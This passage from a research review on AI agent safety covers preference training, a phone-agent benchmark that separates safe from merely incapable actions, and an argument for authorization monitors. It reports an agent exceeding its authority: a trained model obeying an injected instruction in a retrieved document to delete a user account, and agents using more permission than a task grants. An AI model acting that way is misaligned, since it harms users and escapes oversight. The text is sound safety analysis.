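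One DPO result from one model is too little to establish Yin and colleagues' claim that the trade-off is fundamental. The pairs in which the tool was available should have protected the model's usefulness, but their stated loss has no imitation term. Displacement could therefore have made correct tool calls less likely even though the pairs favoured them over refusals. Adding an imitation term and varying the proportion of the two kinds of pair would show how much of the drop in usefulness is unavoidable.

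### Safe choices and inability to act

The task reward matters because a model that never called a tool would have a perfect score on invented calls. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine the same problem in agents that operate phones. They collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 apps, mostly in a Chinese Android environment, and asked eight agents for the next action.

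In one case, the user wants to download a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. An agent that taps an empty part of the screen also spends no money, but it hasn't made a safe choice. Tang and colleagues count such responses separately. The table shows four of the agents on the 684 cases that a program could score:

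| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

Gemini chose the safe action three times as often as AutoGLM, but the two took the unsafe action about equally often, so they would look equally safe if only harmful actions were counted. The last column excludes responses that were neither safe nor unsafe, so it measures judgement separately from the ability to act.

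Across the eight agents, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly with producing a relevant action (0.91) and only weakly with choosing the safe one (0.24), though the second figure is very uncertain with so few agents. Tang and colleagues got firmer evidence from an experiment on 200 cases. Removing the screenshots lowered the average rate of unsafe actions from 13.0 to 4.1 percent, but the share of responses that were neither the safe nor the unsafe action rose from 35.3 to 77.0 percent, so the agents hadn't become more careful.

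That column measures more than inability. When the team's prompt allowed Gemini to act without asking in more cases, its share in the column rose from 30.0 to 46.5 percent, although its abilities were the same. The column also includes some sensible actions that the scoring key didn't list, such as asking the user for confirmation.

The same distinction applies to training, where a preference loss that makes unsafe actions less likely may make either safe actions or useless ones more likely. The rate of harm falls in both cases, so it doesn't show which has happened. SafeBranch's measure of safe completion avoids this problem because an agent that does nothing completes no tasks.

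### Can training teach an agent what it may do?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue against relying on training for this kind of safety. A model can learn to recognise harmful text because such text is harmful whoever asked for it, but whether an action is safe depends on what the user authorised. An action exceeds its authority when auth(a), the authority it uses, isn't contained in A, the authority the user granted. For example, if a user asks an agent to share one folder and the agent shares the whole account, the action is wrong because the user authorised sharing only the folder. Li and Zhao say that the model has no access to A and can't tell whether an instruction really came from the user, so it can learn only a surface correlate from training, such as words that often appear in attacks.

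Li and Zhao open with the example of a model trained to reject malicious instructions. A retrieved document asked the agent to demonstrate account deletion by removing user 7731, supposedly as part of a test. The original model refused, but the trained model deleted the account. It complied with 78 percent of such attacks, a figure Li and Zhao take from an earlier study. They also cite evidence that models without such training use more authority than a task requires, so they don't attribute the whole problem to bad training.

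The first premise, that harm depends on authority as well as the action, is sound. SameFact relies on it, since the same command is safe in one state and unsafe in another.

The second premise, that the model has no information about authority, is true only of some agents. Li and Zhao show that the grant of authority is missing from the text of the action, but the agent also receives the state, which may include the user's request, a policy document or a record of permissions. Tang and colleagues gave their phone agents a rule about what they could do without asking. In SameFact, changing only the authorization fact moved the models' judgements by 37.5 to 69.2 points, which couldn't happen if the input held no information about authority. Even in the account-deletion case, something in the input led the original model to refuse, though that too may have been a surface cue.

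The third premise, that the agent can then learn only a surface correlate, holds when the information really is missing. Suppose 30 percent of deletion requests are unauthorised and look identical to the rest. An agent that always deletes is wrong 30 percent of the time, and one that always refuses is wrong 70 percent. Training on more pairs can't bring the error rate below 30 percent. But the agent can ask the user, and it can be trained to recognise when to ask.

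When the state does contain the grant of permission, a model may still learn a shortcut, but it doesn't have to. SafeBranch provides some evidence that models can avoid shortcuts, because training on pairs made agents safer on tasks with new target objects. However, its hazards were physical and the agent could find them in the state, so the result is little evidence about permission.

Li and Zhao's remedy is a monitor outside the model that checks each action against what the user has authorized, then permits it, narrows it or refers it to a person. The best reply is that the monitor needs a record of that authorization too. A developer who can write this record for the monitor can also put it in the agent's prompt, which would give the agent the information it lacked.

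The monitor adds reliability. A program that compares a folder's name with a list of permitted folders gives the same answer every time, whereas GLM took 98.3 percent of the unsafe actions in SameFact even when it was given the relevant fact. If the monitor stores the owner's permissions separately, a false claim on a web page that the owner has approved a deletion also can't change its decision. These are strong reasons to use a monitor, but training on pairs can still be useful.

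Li and Zhao say that specifying an agent's authority for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem. A user who asks an agent to tidy a mailbox has probably not said which messages it may delete. The monitor then has no stated permission to check a deletion against, so the outcome depends on whether the agent notices that the permission is missing and asks the user.
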